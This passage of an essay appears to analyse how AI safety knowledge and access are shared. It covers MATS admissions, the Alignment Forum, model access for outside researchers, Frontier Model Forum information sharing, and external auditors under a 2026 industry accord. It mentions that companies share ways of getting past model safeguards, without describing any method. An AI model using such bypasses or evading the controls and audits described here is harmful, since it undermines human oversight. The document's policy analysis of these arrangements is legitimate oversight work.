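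It is hard to say how much MATS helps the people it admits. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Contacts evidently matter to alumni, but only 123 people answered, and successful alumni were probably the most likely to reply. Respondents also can't know what would have happened without the program.

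A lottery among applicants near the cut-off would give a much better answer, and it might barely lower the quality of the fellows admitted. MATS (2026) found that application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. These figures cover only people who got in, so applications may be better at weeding out weak candidates than the figures suggest. Still, MATS probably can't say with much confidence that the last fifty people it accepts are stronger than the next fifty it rejects.

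The same analysis recommends drawing reviewers' attention to referees from AI safety organisations. That seems like a mistake, because it would give applicants' contacts more weight in admissions, even though such references added little to predictions of fellows' performance once other information was included.

### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a public discussion site where many AI safety researchers post results, sometimes before writing a paper. The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot. To join, an author has to gain "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. Transformer reports that working on AI alignment professionally isn't enough.

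This resembles arXiv's endorsement system, except that newcomers don't need to know a member first. They can build a public record on LessWrong and let members find it. But writing many good posts takes time, and a researcher with friends among the members will probably find readers sooner. The forum could show how well this works for strangers by publishing how many people become members each year and how many of them had already worked with a member.

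Open posting also doesn't guarantee a wide audience. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some claims popular there lead established academics to dismiss its users as overconfident beginners. Academics who think this are unlikely to look there for results. CERN's list avoided this problem because physicists already respected the laboratory that compiled it.

### Access to models

Outsiders can pay to use many models through a company's programming interface, but Strauss and colleagues point out that this often hides internal details important for safety research. Outsiders also usually can't see companies' records of how people use their models and how the models fail. Academic partnerships can provide more access, but companies typically impose tight restrictions and require their approval before publication.

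An outsider who accepts these terms may learn a lot but be unable to tell anyone. In that case, the partnership adds a person to the circle without adding to what the public knows. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers structured access to data from deployed systems, with legal protection for companies that disclose it. This would help people studying how the public uses AI, but it wouldn't be enough to study a model during training, as was done with OpenAI's o3.

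Even some lab employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics. The advantage of insiders is therefore better measured by what each person can use than by where they work.

Labs could make grants of access much more informative by publishing how many people applied, how many succeeded and how many had previously worked with the lab.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit with six member companies, which Meserole (2026), its director, lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

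- Vulnerabilities, such as ways of getting past a model's safeguards.
- Threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model.
- Worrying capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. Von Hippel's model of rival steel firms may explain why companies might agree to share. If criminals use the same trick against every company's AI model, each company gains from a warning and loses little by giving one. A company would probably lose more by sharing a method that makes its AI model much more reliable than its rivals', and the agreement's three categories don't obviously cover such methods.

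In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of methods for bypassing safeguards, and improved safety protocols. It said this sharing had supported their efforts to make their models safer, but gave no numbers. The NIH asked biologists which memos had changed their decisions. The Forum could similarly report how many warnings members sent and how many led to a fix, without describing the warnings themselves.

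The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It also wants to build channels to governments and others, and to share tools that it considers too sensitive to publish. These steps would widen access, but not to independent researchers. Excluding them may be right for a method of bypassing safeguards against biological weapons, but it is harder to justify for a safety protocol that nobody could misuse.

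### Evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators such as METR read a company's private evidence and publish their conclusions. But Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. That experience helps them spot what a company has left out, but it probably also explains some of the social ties to lab staff that METR has disclosed.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee that receives reports from all of these. Trump called the accord morally binding, a phrase also used of the Chatham House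 Rule.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the January date. They set no date for finishing an audit.

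An auditor who reports only to the board could make a company safer, because directors may learn of problems that staff had played down. But other researchers would learn nothing from the audit. The companies also choose and presumably pay their auditors, who may want to be hired again. Few people outside the labs know how to evaluate frontier models, so many auditors may come from the same small network as everyone else.

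Each company could let its auditor publish a short opinion on whether the controls work and describe anything the company removed from that opinion. METR has already published reviews on roughly these terms, and Anthropic agreed to them.
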